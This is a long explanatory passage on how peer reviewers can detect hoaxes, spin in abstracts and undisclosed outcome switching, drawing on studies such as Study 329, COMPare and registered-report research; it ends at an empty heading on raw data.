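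A disguised paper can exploit reviewers' charity and trust. When a step in the argument looks strange, a charitable reviewer looks for a reading on which it makes sense, and may supply reasoning the hoaxer never had. A trusting reviewer who reads about 1,000 hours of fieldwork asks how it was done but seldom questions whether it happened. Reviewers also explain what to fix. Lagerspetz counted 37 reviews of 11 Grievance Studies manuscripts, averaging 1,037 words each and suggesting 97 further things to read. One reviewer said they had rarely seen an author respond to comments so conscientiously. In Lagerspetz's view, the project ended up testing whether three educated outsiders could learn to write acceptable papers with expert help.

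Levy nevertheless advises reviewers not to become more suspicious. Signs of a hoax are almost always ambiguous, so a suspicious reader can see one in either complicated or simple prose. He expects suspicion to breed more suspicion, especially of counterintuitive or politically contentious papers. He also cites evidence that people are bad at detecting deception in person, and suspects they would be no better at detecting hoaxes.

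Levy does not measure how much harm suspicion would do, but a made-up example shows why it could be large. Suppose that one submission in 1,000 is a hoax, and that suspicious reviewers catch half of the hoaxes but wrongly accuse 2% of honest authors. Among 10,000 papers, they would catch five hoaxes and accuse about 200 honest authors. Levy prefers measures that institutions apply to everyone. He thinks that rules requiring authors to share data make hoaxes harder, though they help little in fields such as philosophy. Identity checks would have stopped "Helen Wilson", but he expects little from them in general. The hoaxers oppose identity checks because they think scholarship should be judged on its merits, whoever wrote it.

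### What a reviewer should do differently

Reviewers can stay charitable about what a paper means while being stricter about claims they have to take on trust. One way is to imagine the author announcing that they never believed the conclusion and made up whatever nobody could check. An argument like the one in *Hypatia* might still hold, but a paper like the dog park study would not, and the reviewer would know which claims rested on the author's word. The reviewer can then ask for field notes or raw data, which take more work to fake than the extra detail about fieldwork that the dog park reviewers requested and the authors wrote.

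Reviewers should also be careful when they agree with a paper. One reviewer for *Fat Studies* quoted the claim that "a fat body is a legitimately built body" and added, "Absolutely agreed." A reviewer for *Feminist Theory* was "extremely sympathetic" to the argument and politics of one of the *Mein Kampf* papers but still recommended against publishing it. To keep agreement from standing in for approval, a reviewer can ask whether they would accept the same method if it had led to the opposite conclusion. The hoaxes did not test this, but the orthopaedic reviewers found fewer errors in a trial with a positive result, which is a reason to ask.

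Reviewers who lack the expertise to judge part of a paper should say so in the report and ask the editor to find someone who can. Levy thinks the editors of *Social Text* reasonably treated Sokal's position as a physics professor as good evidence that he knew his subject. Sokal's own criticism seems fairer, because the editors could easily have asked another physicist. When reviewers find a fatal flaw, they should state plainly that revision cannot fix it. An editor can still ignore that, as some who received Bohannon's hoax papers may have done, but won't mistake the flaw for a minor one.

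## Check each claim against the reported results

Some unsupported claims are visible in the paper itself. A reviewer can find them by taking the claims one at a time and looking up the result behind each:

1. List every claim in the title, the abstract and the conclusion, in the authors' exact words.
2. Find the result that each claim rests on, with its margin of error. Mark any claim that has none.
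3. Compare the claim with the result for scope (who and what the team studied), strength (how large and how certain the effect is) and causal wording (whether the design can show that one thing caused another).
4. Rewrite the claim at the strength the result allows, and put the new wording in the review, so that the authors have something specific to accept or dispute.

### A trial that found no clear difference

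*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints a real abstract that is useful for practicing this check. The trial compared two drugs, "treatment A" and "comparator B", in 400 postmenopausal women whose advanced breast cancer had worsened despite earlier hormone treatment. The primary outcome, or main measure of success, was the time until the cancer progressed. The abstract concludes that A was "at least as effective as comparator B", with results "slightly favoring treatment A". It also calls A an additional option for women whose disease progresses on tamoxifen, a hormone drug.

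The claim "at least as effective" is based on a hazard ratio of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14, P = .43). A hazard ratio compares how fast patients in two groups get worse, so 0.92 means the rate of progression was 8% lower with A. The confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. Here it runs from 26% lower to 14% higher, so the trial did not show that A works better.

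The trial did not show that the drugs are equally good either, because a trial that is too small will also fail to find a difference. To claim that A is at least as effective, researchers need to decide in advance how much worse it could be and still be acceptable. The worst plausible case here is a rate 14% higher, which would support the claim if the limit were 25% but not if it were 10%. The abstract gives no limit, so a reviewer should look for one in the methods section and check when the team set it.

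The claim "slightly favoring treatment A" rests on mixed results. In both groups, 17.5% of women responded to treatment. The share who either responded or stayed stable for at least 24 weeks was 42.2% with A and 36.1% with B, but the confidence interval for that difference ran from −4 to 16 percentage points. Only the duration of response clearly favoured A, with a ratio of 1.35 (1.10 to 1.67) across all patients.

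Some of the medians look more impressive than they are. Responses lasted a median of 19.0 months with A and 10.8 with B, but these figures cover only the 70 or so women, out of 400, who responded. Random assignment makes the two full groups comparable, but not the responders within them. The median time to progression was 5.4 months with A and 3.4 with B, but a median marks only the point at which half the group had got worse. The hazard ratio, which summarises the whole follow-up, was 0.92, which indicates a smaller gain.

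A reviewer should also work back from the results to the abstract to see what the authors left out. Researchers who later rewrote this abstract without spin added the time until treatment failed, which did not differ significantly between A and B (hazard ratio 0.96, P = .69), and the deaths, which were 35.4% with A and 33.5% with B. Neither result shows a clear advantage for A.

The stated purpose refers to women who had received any earlier hormone treatment, but the conclusion refers to tamoxifen, so a reviewer should also check how many of the women had taken tamoxifen. The causal wording is acceptable because the trial assigned treatments at random.

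The rewritten abstract concludes that A "was not more effective" than B. Even that is slightly too strong, since the data are compatible with a 26% lower rate of progression with A. A more accurate conclusion would be that the trial did not show that A delayed progression longer than B, and that duration of response, a secondary outcome, was longer with A.

Authors can also oversell a significant result. Boutron and Ravaud cite a study that found a relative risk of 0.95 (0.93 to 0.97) and concluded that complex interventions "can help elderly people to live safely and independently". The effect was statistically significant, but the conclusion should have said that it was only a 5% relative reduction.

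### The main forms of spin

Randomised trials have a design that supports causal claims, but many other studies of treatments do not. Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues (2015), in *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies*, examined 128 studies in which researchers had not assigned treatments by chance. They sorted the spin into three categories:

- **Misleading reporting** leaves out or dresses up what happened. One abstract called a switch between two drugs "well tolerated", although 45 of 116 patients had adverse events and 13 stopped treatment because of them.
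- **Misleading interpretation** draws more from a result than it can support. One abstract reported that automated chest compression "resulted in a higher rate of survival to hospital". The study had 66 patients, and the odds ratio of 1.69 had a confidence interval from 0.79 to 3.63.
- **Inadequate extrapolation** extends a result to other people or to medical practice. After following 109 patients, one team advised that surgeons "should not hesitate" to cut the bone in difficult cases.

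At least one form of spin appeared in 84% of the abstracts. The most common was causal wording, in 53%. For example, the abstract of a study of ten patients stated that an antiviral drug "resulted in complete resolution of retinitis", an inflammation of the eye. The study had compared the patients only with themselves before treatment, so nobody could tell how many would have recovered anyway. A reviewer could suggest "retinitis resolved after treatment" instead. Lazarus and colleagues also found too little attention to harms in 27% of abstracts, promotional language in 26% and unjustified advice for practice in 20%.

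Spin is more common in some types of study than in others. A systematic review covered 35 reports on spin in medical research, nearly all published between 2007 and 2017. The table gives the median share of papers with spin across the counts in the review, with the range in brackets.

| Type of study | Spin in the abstract | Spin in the main text |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome | 61% (40–68%) | 60% (36–71%) |
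| Non-randomised trials | 65% (46–84%) | 84% (82–86%) |
| Observational studies | 31% (24–39%) | 86% (one count) |
| Studies of diagnostic accuracy | no count | 44% (31–57%) |
| Systematic reviews and meta-analyses | no count | 26% (24–28%) |

Most of these figures rest on two or three counts, though each figure for randomised trials rests on five. Newer counts vary even more. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found spin in 35% of 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer. At the other extreme is a review titled *Ninety-Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin*.

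Much of that gap probably comes from definitions. The physiotherapy review counted an abstract as having spin if it didn't mention adverse events, and 90% didn't. *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* found spin in 88% of 147 small trials related to hip and knee replacement. Such trials are meant to test whether a larger trial is practical, so the reviewers counted any paper that stressed the treatment's benefits instead. Readers should therefore check what the researchers counted as spin before comparing prevalence figures.

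Spin is most common in abstracts' conclusions. *Evaluation of spin in abstracts of papers in psychiatry and psychology journals* (Jellison, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) examined 116 trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes and found spin in 2% of titles, 21% of abstracts' results sections and 49% of abstracts' conclusions. In *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, the corresponding figures for 93 trials were 11%, 41% and 48%. For a reviewer with little time, the best place to start is the last two sentences of the abstract.

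Reviewers should do this check whether or not a paper has commercial funding. Jellison and colleagues found no link between industry funding and spin, but only 12 of the trials they examined had industry funding, so they could easily have missed a link.

### What spin does to readers

Isabelle Boutron and colleagues tested how spin affects specialists in a randomised trial published in 2014. They took 30 abstracts of cancer trials that had nonsignificant primary outcomes and spin in the conclusion, and wrote a version of each without the spin. Then they randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract, either with or without spin. All the clinicians had experience of running or reporting trials or of reviewing grants. Each clinician rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

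The average rating was 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. The difference was 0.71 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35), so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice this estimate. Both averages are low, which suggests that spin made these readers somewhat less sceptical but did not convince them. With spin, they were also more interested in reading the full paper (5.1 against 4.3).

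The clinicians rated the trials with spin as less rigorous (4.5 against 5.1), whereas reviewers in Emerson's experiment scored identical methods higher when the result was positive. Perhaps experienced readers notice that an abstract with spin gives little space to its main result, and trust the study less, but still think better of the drug. If so, a reviewer who feels uneasy about an abstract may still be influenced by it.

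Spin had a larger effect in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of spin in health news stories*. In each trial, 300 participants answered much the same question about benefit. The average rating was 7.5 with spin and 5.8 without for stories about preclinical research, and 7.6 and 5.8 for stories about early trials in patients.

Language models can be more susceptible to spin than specialists. Yun and colleagues gave the cancer abstracts to 22 models from 2023 and 2024 and asked them the same questions. Spin raised the models' ratings of benefit by an average of 3.38 points on the 0 to 10 scale. Every model was more affected than the clinicians, even those that could recognise spin when asked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at recognising it, correctly classifying 97% of the abstracts as having spin or not. The models averaged 67%, and guessing would have given 50%.

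When Yun and colleagues told the models to look for spin before rating the treatment, the effect fell to 1.14 points. Newer models may do better without this instruction, but it takes almost no effort to add. Anyone who asks an AI system to summarise a trial can first ask it to compare the conclusion with the primary outcome.

### How much spin survives review

Reviewers catch spin, but not where it is most common. In 2016, the team that had classified spin in 128 non-randomised studies reported how peer review had changed what appear to be the same papers. They compared each submitted manuscript with its published version and examined the reviewers' requests. Reviewers identified at least one example of spin in 70 of the papers (55%). They pointed out 123 examples in total, and authors completely deleted 82 of them (67%).

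Reviewers did much worse with the abstracts' conclusions, missing spin there in 97 of the 128 papers (76%). Because that total includes any papers whose abstracts had no spin in the conclusion, the miss rate among papers with spin there must have been at least 76%. Lazarus and colleagues had earlier counted only 26 of the published abstracts as having conclusions free of spin.

Reviewers also made some papers worse by asking for more spin. They did so in 19 papers (15%), and the authors complied in 11 cases. A reviewer who asks authors to explain what a finding means for patients can easily ask for more than the results support, so reviewers should apply the four-step check to their own requests too.

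*Peer review reduces spin in PCORI research reports* (Mayo-Wilson, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) describes a more successful system. PCORI, an American research funder, must publish a final report on every project it pays for. Its editors cannot reject a weak report, so they keep asking for changes until it meets their standards. The reviewers usually include a specialist in research methods, and the process specifically aims to make conclusions match results.

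PCORI's reviewers and editors commented on spin in 55 of 64 reports (86%). The researchers revised 38 of these reports in response and gave a satisfactory reason for not revising another nine. Nobody counted the spin that the reviewers missed, so 86% is not a detection rate. Still, these reviewers raised the problem more often than the journal reviewers did, and their comments usually led to changes.

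Those changes often did not carry over to the journals. Of 44 related journal articles to which the comments could apply, 27 (61%) contained the same spin. Among articles that journals accepted after the authors had received PCORI's comments, the share was still 58%. At least some authors seem to have corrected a claim in their report to the funder but not in the journal article. Reviewers who know of a funder's report on the same study can compare its conclusion with the manuscript's.

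Instructions to authors have not solved the problem either. In a randomised trial at the journal *BMJ Open* (Ghannad, Yang and colleagues, 2021), editors sent some authors short instructions about spin in the abstract's conclusion. The instructions did not significantly reduce spin, and the journal summary of the trial is titled *An unsuccessful initiative to reduce 'spin' in biomedical literature*. As with the breast cancer drugs, a nonsignificant result does not prove there was no effect, but it is consistent with the disappointing results Speich and colleagues got from emailing reminders to reviewers.

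Closer editing may improve abstracts more. HealthDay's *Peer review, editorial process yield improvements in RCT abstracts* reports a comparison of trial abstracts at submission and publication. Conclusions improved in 48% of abstracts in five leading general medical journals, compared with 27% in other journals. The leading journals may attract authors who revise more willingly, so the comparison doesn't prove that their editing caused the difference.

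### Tools that compare claims with evidence

Because people often miss spin in conclusions, several teams have tried to automate the check. The doctoral thesis *Assisted authoring for avoiding inadequate claims in scientific reporting* describes an early prototype, DeSpin, that looked for warning signs such as statements that two treatments were similar.

Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, used a simpler method. They asked a language model whether a cancer trial had met its primary outcome, first showing it only the conclusion of the abstract, then the title and full abstract. If the model answered yes from the conclusion and correctly answered no from the full abstract, the conclusion was probably misleading.

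With the best model, GPT-o1, this happened in ten of 250 trials, 104 of which had failed to meet their primary outcome. Six of the ten conclusions did not mention the primary outcome, one reported an improvement in a subgroup, and one did not distinguish primary from secondary outcomes. The other two were false alarms, because the model had mistaken the comparison treatment for the new one.

Ten is a small share of 104, given that people who look for spin in such trials often find it in about half. The method probably misses a good deal of spin, though the samples differ and Koechli and colleagues did not have people count all the spin in theirs. Reviewers can apply the same idea without software by reading only the abstract's conclusion and asking whether the trial met its main goal.

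RIGOURATE, a tool from January 2026, scores how far a claim goes beyond its evidence. To build it, James, Xiao and colleagues collected 872 papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICLR, another machine-learning conference. Eight language models picked out 10,641 sentences in the abstracts and introductions that stated the authors' own claims. The models then searched the rest of each paper for text, tables and figures that supported each claim, and scored the claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), once using only the paper and again with each of its peer reviews. The team used these judgements to train smaller models to find the evidence, score the claim and explain the score.

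In a demonstration, the tool scored several versions of one claim about how a language model represents sentences, all against the same evidence. A version that began "We formally prove" scored 0.85 because the evidence consisted of experiments and plots, not a proof. A more modest version that began "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1.

The automatic scores showed fair agreement with human ratings in a small test. Two evaluators with doctoral-level expertise rated 30 claims alongside their evidence, and their ratings agreed with the automatic scores at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. After training, the best of the smaller models improved from 0.32 to 0.58 on a different measure, which compared its scores with the eight models' average scores rather than with human ratings.

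The tool can miss much of the relevant evidence. For each claim, the best search model's top 20 passages contained only 48% of the evidence that the eight models had marked as relevant. A claim might get a high score because the tool overlooked the table that supports it. James and colleagues recommend treating a high score as a reason for a person to look more closely, not as grounds for rejection.

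Another tool checks whether a paper's methods deliver the novelty that its introduction promises. In *Do Methods Support the Claims?*, Ballakuraya, Mahyari and Srinivasan (2026) asked four scientists to rate how well the tool's comments on 20 papers matched those of human reviewers. The average was 3.29 out of 5, where 3 means the tool raised about half of the reviewers' concerns. The two more experienced scientists gave an average of 3.75 and the other two 2.83, so the result depends considerably on the rater.

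Human reviewers are also a doubtful standard for this task. A tool that perfectly matched the reviewers of the 128 medical papers would miss most of the spin in the papers' conclusions. A better test would use claims that specialists had already compared with the results, much as Boutron's team did with the cancer abstracts.

### When every claim matches its result

A reviewer can carry out all four steps correctly and still pass a misleading paper, because the check relies on the results and methods that the authors chose to report. Boutron and Ravaud describe a survey covering 2,235 reports in Chinese medical journals, all presented as randomised trials. Only about 7% of the studies had used genuine randomisation. A reviewer reading one of the others would have found causal claims and a design that seemed to justify them. The researchers who ran the survey discovered the problem by asking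 authors how they had formed the groups.

RIGOURATE has the same limitation, since it compares a paper's claims only with the evidence in that paper.

A reviewer also relies on the authors to say which outcome was primary. Suppose the breast cancer researchers had seen in their data that only the duration of response clearly favoured treatment A, and had then named it as their primary outcome. Their abstract could have reported a clear success, and every claim in it would have matched the reported results.

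## Compare the paper with the plan made before the results

In medical research, outcome switching means reporting different measures of success from those fixed before the study, without disclosing the change. Such a paper can be consistent from start to finish, so a reviewer needs a plan that the team wrote before it knew the results to detect the switch.

### Why the choice of outcome matters

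Suppose a team tests a useless drug on ten independent outcomes, using the usual 5% significance threshold. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Half of false positives would make the drug look harmful, and the team is unlikely to build a paper around one. The chance of at least one false positive that favours the drug across the ten outcomes is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. A reader who sees only the successful outcome would assume a risk of 2.5%, about a ninth of the actual figure.

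Real outcomes are rarely independent. Patients in less pain also tend to sleep better, for example, and overlap of this kind lowers the chance of a false positive. But a team can also measure each outcome after four weeks or eight, and report it as an average score or as the share of patients who improved, so ten outcomes can offer many more than ten chances. (Choosing the best of an AI system's many runs creates the same problem.)

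A team can limit the risk of false positives by naming one primary outcome in advance or by correcting for the number of tests. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni method, divides the significance threshold by that number. With ten tests, a 5% threshold becomes 0.5% for each test, which brings the overall chance of a false positive back to about 4.9%. But a reviewer can't tell whether a correction is adequate without knowing how many outcomes the team tested, which the paper may not report.

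Preregistration, which means publishing a study's plan with a date before the results are known, makes this easier to check. Two large public registries for clinical trials, ClinicalTrials.gov and ISRCTN, opened in 2000, and in 2005 the ICMJE's member journals began considering only trials registered before the first patient enrolled. Psychologists and economists have since set up similar registries, though preregistration is far from standard outside medicine.

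Published papers often depart from these plans. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (TARG Meta-Research Group, 2023) combined 89 articles that had compared studies with their plans, nearly all in medicine. Between 29% and 37% of studies had a discrepancy in a primary outcome, and 50% to 75% had one in a secondary outcome. Only 4% to 19% of the studies with an outcome discrepancy disclosed one.

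Between 49% and 66% of these discrepancies favoured statistically significant results. Carelessness or practical difficulties may explain many of the others. Industry-funded studies were somewhat less likely to have a discrepancy, so reviewers shouldn't limit this check to commercial research.

### How to make the comparison

1. Find the registration number in the paper and open the registry entry. If there is no number, search the registries by title, author, sponsor and treatment. Look for a full study protocol too, since it usually gives more detail.
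2. Open the entry's history of changes and find the last version from before the first participant enrolled.
3. Compare the primary outcomes, including how and when the team planned to measure them. Then compare the sample size and the statistical analysis.
4. List the differences in the review and ask the authors to disclose and explain each one in the paper.

The dates matter because authors can edit a registry entry at any time, and a plan written late may already reflect the results. *Outcome reporting bias is a problem in high impact factor neurology journals* (Howard, Scott and colleagues, 2017) found that 81 of 180 trials were registered only after they began enrolling patients. In psychology, some authors link to a project page they can still change instead of a permanent registration.

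Howard and colleagues looked for five kinds of discrepancy between the registry and the paper: a registered primary outcome missing from the paper, a registered primary outcome reported as secondary, a new primary outcome, a registered secondary outcome reported as primary, and a change in timing. They found 180 discrepancies, most often new primary outcomes (61), changes in timing (53) and missing primary outcomes (38). Of the 82 they could check against a reported p-value, 54 (66%) favoured a significant result.

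One trial in the TARG group's review, of focused ultrasound as a treatment for tremor, combined several of these. Its registered primary outcome was the severity of complications, and tremor was a secondary outcome with follow-up of about a year. In the published paper, the primary outcome was the change in hand tremor after three months. The main question had changed from whether the treatment was safe to whether it worked.

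A change in sample size can be innocent, since many teams struggle to recruit enough patients. But a team that keeps checking its data and stops as soon as the result is significant raises its chance of a false positive. Reviewers can ask who decided to stop, when, and whether they had seen any results.

Reviewers should ask researchers to disclose changes to the original plan, but shouldn't require them to stick to it. CONSORT, the main reporting standard for randomised trials, allows researchers to change the planned outcomes after a trial begins as long as they report the changes and give reasons. For example, a team that learns halfway through that a questionnaire doesn't work serves readers better by switching to a better one and reporting the switch.

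### How often reviewers look

Most reviewers do not make this comparison. In *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud (2013) surveyed trial authors and journal reviewers. Of the 676 respondents who had recently reviewed a report of a clinical trial, only 232 (34%) had looked at the registry. The true share may be lower, because many respondents reviewed for leading journals and may have known more about registration than most reviewers.

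Those who looked usually acted on what they found. Of the 232, 206 said they had mentioned a difference in their review, 46 said they had advised the editor not to accept the paper, and eight said they had done nothing. Mathieu and colleagues did not report how many found a difference. Among the 386 who said they had not looked, the most common reasons were the lack of a registration number in the manuscript (34%) and a lack of time (33%). Twenty-six percent did not think registry information was useful for a review, and 13 people assumed that the journal had already checked.

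Authors' accounts also suggest that reviewers seldom raise the issue. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* (Hopewell, Witt and colleagues, 2018) surveyed authors about 258 published trials. Only eight (3%) said that an editor or reviewer had asked them to change or clarify the primary outcome, while 94 (36%) had received requests for additional analyses. In 72 of those 94 cases, the published article did not indicate that the extra analyses were unplanned. Reviewers who ask for a new analysis should therefore also ask the authors to label it as unplanned, or readers may mistake it for a planned one.

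### What happened when outsiders checked

Over six weeks in late 2015, five leading medical journals published 67 trials, and a team at Oxford compared each paper with its plan. Whenever a paper departed from its plan without disclosing it, the team sent the journal a correction letter. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) reports that 58 of the trials (87%) needed a letter and that the journals published 23 of the letters.

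| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

The 87% includes many small departures, because the team counted any undisclosed difference and did not judge whether it changed a trial's conclusion. The papers reported 76% of primary outcomes correctly, compared with 55% of secondary outcomes. Thirteen trials (19%) left out at least one primary outcome. The papers also contained 365 undeclared new outcomes, an average of 5.4 per trial.

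Editors gave several reasons for not acting. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* said they lacked space to report every planned outcome, which is hard to reconcile with all the unplanned outcomes they published. The *New England Journal* added that any interested reader could compare the documents, but doing so took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial. *JAMA* thought mistakes in a registry entry were more the responsibility of the people who run the registries.

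The editors of *Annals* had a better argument. They pointed out that registry entries can be vague or out of date, and that experience sometimes shows a planned outcome to be a poor one. Fixing outcomes in advance matters, they wrote, but "it is not an altar at which to worship". Goldacre and colleagues did find one *Annals* trial whose protocol and two registry entries, all from the same period, listed three different sets of planned outcomes. But researchers who find that a planned outcome is poor should change it openly, which CONSORT allows. When the plan itself is vague, readers cannot rule out that the team chose the outcome later, so reviewers can ask the authors to admit the vagueness in the paper.

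### Study 329

Outcome switching can also remain in a paper after reviewers notice that something is wrong. In Study 329, the drug company SmithKline Beecham (now part of GSK) tested its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil or Seroxat) on adolescents with major depression. According to Psychiatric News (2015), 275 patients aged 12 to 18 took paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks.

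The plan had two primary outcomes, both based on the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of depression severity. They were the average fall in the score and the share of patients who responded, meaning their score fell by at least half or ended at 8 or below. Paroxetine did not do significantly better than the placebo on either outcome.

*Industry-Sponsored Ghostwriting in Clinical Trial Reporting* (McHenry and Jureidini, 2008) uses about 10,000 pages of company documents, made public through a lawsuit, to work out how this turned into a favourable paper. The company hired a medical communications firm, whose writer prepared the first draft from a synopsis of the company's study report. The full report clearly identified two primary outcomes, but the draft listed eight primary outcomes, and paroxetine did better than placebo on four of them. When a company statistician objected that this was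 misleading, the only change was to call the outcomes "Depression Related" instead of "Primary".

Four successes out of eight is weaker evidence here than it may sound. The list of eight outcomes first appeared in a draft written after the results were in, and different measures of the same patients' depression tend to rise and fall together. If the team had fixed eight independent outcomes in advance and the drug did nothing, four or more false positives would occur in fewer than one in 2,000 trials. That calculation doesn't apply here, but a reader of the draft had no way of knowing that.

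*JAMA* reviewed the paper first, followed by the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry*. The trial had ended before the public registries opened, but the second journal's reviewers still asked good questions. According to *the lesson of Study 329*, a post on the blog 1boringoldman by a member of the team that later reanalysed the trial, the reviewers began by writing that the results "do not clearly demonstrate efficacy for paroxetine". They asked where the planned primary outcomes were and why the authors had not used the Bonferroni correction. One warned the authors not to overstate how well the drug worked.

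The authors put the primary outcomes back, though McHenry and Jureidini argue that the way they were presented made one look positive. The paper, which the journal accepted in February 2001, listed the psychiatrist Martin Keller and 21 others as authors and still concluded that paroxetine was effective and safe. After seeing the results, an employee of the company's public relations firm wrote more frankly in an email that the study "did not really show Paxil was effective" for adolescents.

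Careful readers could find the problem from the published paper alone. According to 1boringoldman, Jureidini and a colleague, Tonkin, wrote to the journal in 2003 that paroxetine had not differed significantly from the placebo on either primary outcome. The following year, New York's attorney general sued the company, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data. The journal's editor told the BBC in 2007 that she had no regrets about publishing the study, because it had prompted useful discussion.

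In *Restoring Study 329*, Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the trial according to its original plan. Scores on the Hamilton scale fell by an average of 10.7 points with paroxetine, 9.0 with imipramine and 9.1 with the placebo (P = 0.20). Neither drug was significantly better than the placebo on any planned primary or secondary outcome. They also found that serious harms, including suicidal thoughts and behaviour, were more common with paroxetine.

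Some of the reanalysts had a stake in the outcome. One had been an expert witness against the company in lawsuits over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid Jureidini to analyse documents for a class action over this study. But the results on effectiveness do not depend much on trusting them, because they used outcomes the company had chosen, sent the company their analysis plan in advance, and published their data tables and code.

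Their findings on harms depend more on judgement. They reclassified some events they thought the company had labelled too mildly, such as suicidal behaviour recorded as "mood lability". They had the original patient forms for only 34% of participants, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data*.

McHenry and Jureidini could not establish who had expanded the list of outcomes, or why. The writer testified that the expansion may have been her own interpretation of the data. The reviewers would not have needed to settle that, because they had already asked for the planned outcomes, and the editor could have refused to publish until the conclusion agreed with those outcomes.

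### Giving reviewers the plan

Journals could show reviewers the registered outcomes. Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End-Points of Randomised Trials*, tested this with 419 manuscripts at 13 medical journals. Each journal began with its usual process and switched at a randomly chosen point to sending reviewers a data sheet. The sheet gave the date of registration, the date enrolment began and the primary outcomes registered at that time. The reviewers did not know about the experiment.

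The data sheet made no clear difference to how often published primary outcomes matched clearly defined outcomes registered in advance. They matched in 40 of 105 papers (38%) without the sheet and 27 of 68 (40%) with it. After adjusting for differences between journals and over time, Jones and colleagues estimated that the sheet lowered the share of matching papers by 6 percentage points. The 90% confidence interval ran from 27 points lower to 15 points higher, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

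Part of the problem was that 56 of the 173 published papers described trials that researchers had registered late or not at all, so these papers could not have met the standard whatever the reviewers did. Of the other 117, 67 (57%) met it. The standard also required the outcomes to match, so a reviewer who persuaded authors to disclose a change without reversing it would not have improved the score.

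Still, the result resembles what Speich and colleagues found when they emailed reviewers a list of items to check. In both trials, reviewers received useful information, but nobody had the specific job of acting on it.

### Giving one person the job

In *Discrepancy review* (2022), the TARG group had an additional reviewer compare each manuscript with its registration and send the authors a list of recommendations. The group tried this on 21 manuscripts at two journals, *Nicotine and Tobacco Research* and the *European Journal of Personality*. The reviewers knew about research methods but were not specialists in either journal's subject.

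They began with a checklist of 18 features, which took a median of 105 minutes for a clinical trial. They then switched to eight broader questions and told reviewers not to hunt for minor differences, and the median fell to 28 minutes. Checking registrations on the Open Science Framework, a platform popular with psychologists, took 50 minutes. Either check would fit into the roughly four hours that reviewers typically spend on a paper.

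In the 12 manuscripts that the journals later published, authors fully addressed 31 of 59 comments and partly addressed another ten. Three papers accounted for 13 of the 17 ignored comments. Pairs of reviewers mostly agreed about the substantial discrepancies but hardly at all about how important it was to fix them, so editors may need to judge the importance themselves.

This was a feasibility study with no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many of these changes the ordinary reviewers would have secured anyway. Only two of the published papers were main reports of clinical trials, and both still had an undisclosed discrepancy in a secondary outcome. The group proposed a full trial and calculated that 49 manuscripts in each arm would be enough to detect a fall from 33% to 10% in the share of papers with a primary outcome discrepancy.

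Until someone runs such a trial, the evidence for a dedicated reviewer is promising but limited. An editor who wants to try the idea could ask an existing reviewer to spend half an hour on the registration and report on it separately.

### Reviewing the plan before the results exist

Registered reports go further by moving much of the peer review to before the study. *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* describes the process. Reviewers assess the research question and methods before the team collects any data, and if the plan is good enough, the journal provisionally accepts the paper. After the study, reviewers check that the team followed the plan and that the results are sound. Two psychology journals introduced the format in 2013.

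The promise of publication removes much of the motive for switching outcomes. Under its *Registered Reports* rules, for example, the general practice journal BJGP will publish the final article whether or not the results are positive, as long as the researchers complete the study with the approved methods, pass any quality checks set in advance and interpret the results defensibly. First-stage reviewers also have no results to see, so they can't go easier on a method because they like its result, as the orthopaedic reviewers seem to have done.

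Registered reports contain far fewer positive results than ordinary papers. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that the results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 44% of 71 registered reports.

The format may not explain the whole difference, because researchers chose whether to use it. They may prefer it for risky ideas, where a guarantee of publication helps most, or for repeating earlier studies whose findings they doubt. Either preference would lower the share of positive results even if nobody had switched an outcome.

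Those explanations account for the 44% better than the 96%. Researchers often plan a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If every hypothesis in the ordinary papers had been true and every study had met that target, about 80% would have succeeded. To reach 96% honestly, psychologists would need to be right almost always and run much larger studies than they usually do. Selective reporting, or journals' reluctance to publish negative results, is a more likely explanation.

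Registered reports suit studies with a clear question and new data to collect. They are less useful for exploratory work, or when the team has already seen the data. Second-stage reviewers can compare the final methods section with the approved plan line by line, but they still have to trust the team's account of what it did, because a team that made up data to fit the plan could submit the same paper as one that followed it.

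## Ask for the raw data

A team that invents its data can still register a plan and write a careful paper. A reviewer usually needs the raw data to tell that team from an honest one. For a clinical trial, the raw data is a spreadsheet with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, has measured how much difference these spreadsheets make.

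### What patient records revealed at one journal

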